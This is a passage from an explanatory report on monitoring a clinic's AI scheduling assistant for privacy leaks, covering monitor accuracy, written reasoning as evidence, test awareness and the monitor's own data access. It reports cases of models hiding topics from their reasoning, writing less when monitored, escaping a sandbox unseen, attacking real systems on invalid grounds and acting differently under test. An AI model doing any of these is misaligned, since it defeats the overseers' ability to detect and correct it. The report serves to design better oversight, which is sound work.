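A second monitor can recheck the flagged responses. If it is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, about 900 real alerts and 100 false ones remain. But two language models may well misread the same sentence in the same way, so the clinic should measure the combined accuracy rather than calculate it from each monitor's accuracy.

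Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much larger two-stage search for cases in which the company's models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic first scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. This flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. An earlier search had found only three of the four because it left out a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access.

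The 50 missed violations are harder to measure than the false alarms. They make up about 1 in 20,000 of the unflagged responses, so a reviewer who read 1,000 of those at random would have a 5% chance of finding any. The clinic would learn more by planting a few hundred known violations among the responses and counting how many the monitor catches.

### Written reasoning as evidence

If the assistant writes "she is probably pregnant, so a date after the birth would be better" and proposes that date, the clinic has good evidence that the assistant used the inference. The clinic could not have learned this from the date or the log of opened files. If the reasoning doesn't mention pregnancy, the clinic learns much less.

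*Monitoring Monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) separates two properties of written reasoning. Reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and *monitorable* if a reader can use it to identify something that matters, such as whether an action will cause harm. The paper argues that monitorability is enough for most practical purposes, and cites earlier work in which researchers caught models cheating in training by reading their reasoning. That argument is sound if the clinic wants to catch violations. But if the clinic wants to cite the absence of pregnancy from the reasoning as proof that pregnancy played no part in the answer, the reasoning must be faithful.

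Models leave some influences out of their written reasoning, such as the good Spanish and formal wording that Arcuschin and colleagues found. Their search kept only influences that the models rarely mentioned, so it can't show how common such omissions are.

The reasons a model writes down can also be invalid. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a security test. In reconstructions of the test, the model often gave invalid justifications for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. At the clinic, a monitor might similarly accept "later dates give patients time to adjust" as the reason for a date that the assistant chose because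 of a pregnancy.

The newest models also need to write down less of their reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes from tests of unreleased models that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. In the full study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. The Chinese news site ifeng reported that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any steps, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. A pharmacist takes a few seconds to connect folic acid and nausea tablets with pregnancy, so a model would hardly need to write that step down.

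Recent models were also better than older ones at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models leave a topic out without being told to. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored.

Monitoring only a model's actions is not a safe alternative. AISI let models try to escape from a simulated *sandbox*, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped without an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that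 needed the most complicated actions, but an assistant can let a pregnancy affect a date without taking any unusual action.

### Models that suspect a test

In 96% of runs in another of AISI's tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading that reasoning. There is some evidence that models act differently when they consider that they may be in a test. Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2 with tools for reading the model's internal states. In 43% of transcripts, the audit linked the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 (cheema, 2026). In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema objects that Anthropic hardly says whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't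 correct the test results for this effect.

The clinic can calculate a worst case. In its paired test, the date did not change in any of 3,000 pairs of records, which puts the rate of change below 0.1%. But if the assistant recognised the test in 96% of the pairs and behaved differently in those, only the other 120 show how it behaves in ordinary use. With no changes in 120 pairs, the upper limit on the rate is 2.5%, well above the clinic's limit of 1%. The assistant probably recognised the test in fewer than 96% of the pairs, because a pair of routine hearing-aid records looks much less like a test than an invitation to break out of a sandbox does.

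A failed test loses much less of its value than a passed one when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend still treating the bad behaviour as important evidence. If the assistant moves appointments for pregnant patients in a test, the clinic shouldn't dismiss the result because the assistant's reasoning described the patients as invented.

Monitoring real appointments makes it less likely that the assistant is behaving well only because it suspects a test. The clinic could also compare how often the monitor raises an alert in tests and in ordinary use on similar records. A much higher alert rate in ordinary use would suggest that the tests made the assistant's behavior look better than it is.

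### The monitor's own access to data

A monitor reads the same private data as the assistant and often extracts more from it. Guo and colleagues' judge model agreed with a human reviewer on 92% of 50 tasks, but it had a list of every protected fact and the people who must not receive it. At the clinic, a similar list would identify the pregnant patients. *PrivacyFlow*'s planner works out what recipients could infer, so it may record a pregnancy that the assistant would never have inferred. Dong and colleagues' monitor stores each call as the model wrote it and as the monitor allowed it through, so its log would contain the private data from every leak it prevented.

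The clinic therefore also needs a written purpose for the monitor, such as "detecting disclosures that the appointment does not require". That purpose would not allow the vendor to train models on the alerts, or a manager to look up which patients are pregnant. Under the GDPR, monitoring is a further use of health data and needs its own legal basis and an exception under Article 9.

The limits on the assistant's inputs, outputs and memory can apply to the monitor too. The monitor could run on the same secure hardware, report only the type of violation and the sentence concerned, and delete everything else within days. False alarms can also expose private information. In the illustrative example, people would open 9,990 responses in which nothing was wrong, and each may concern a patient who did not expect a stranger to read about her appointment.
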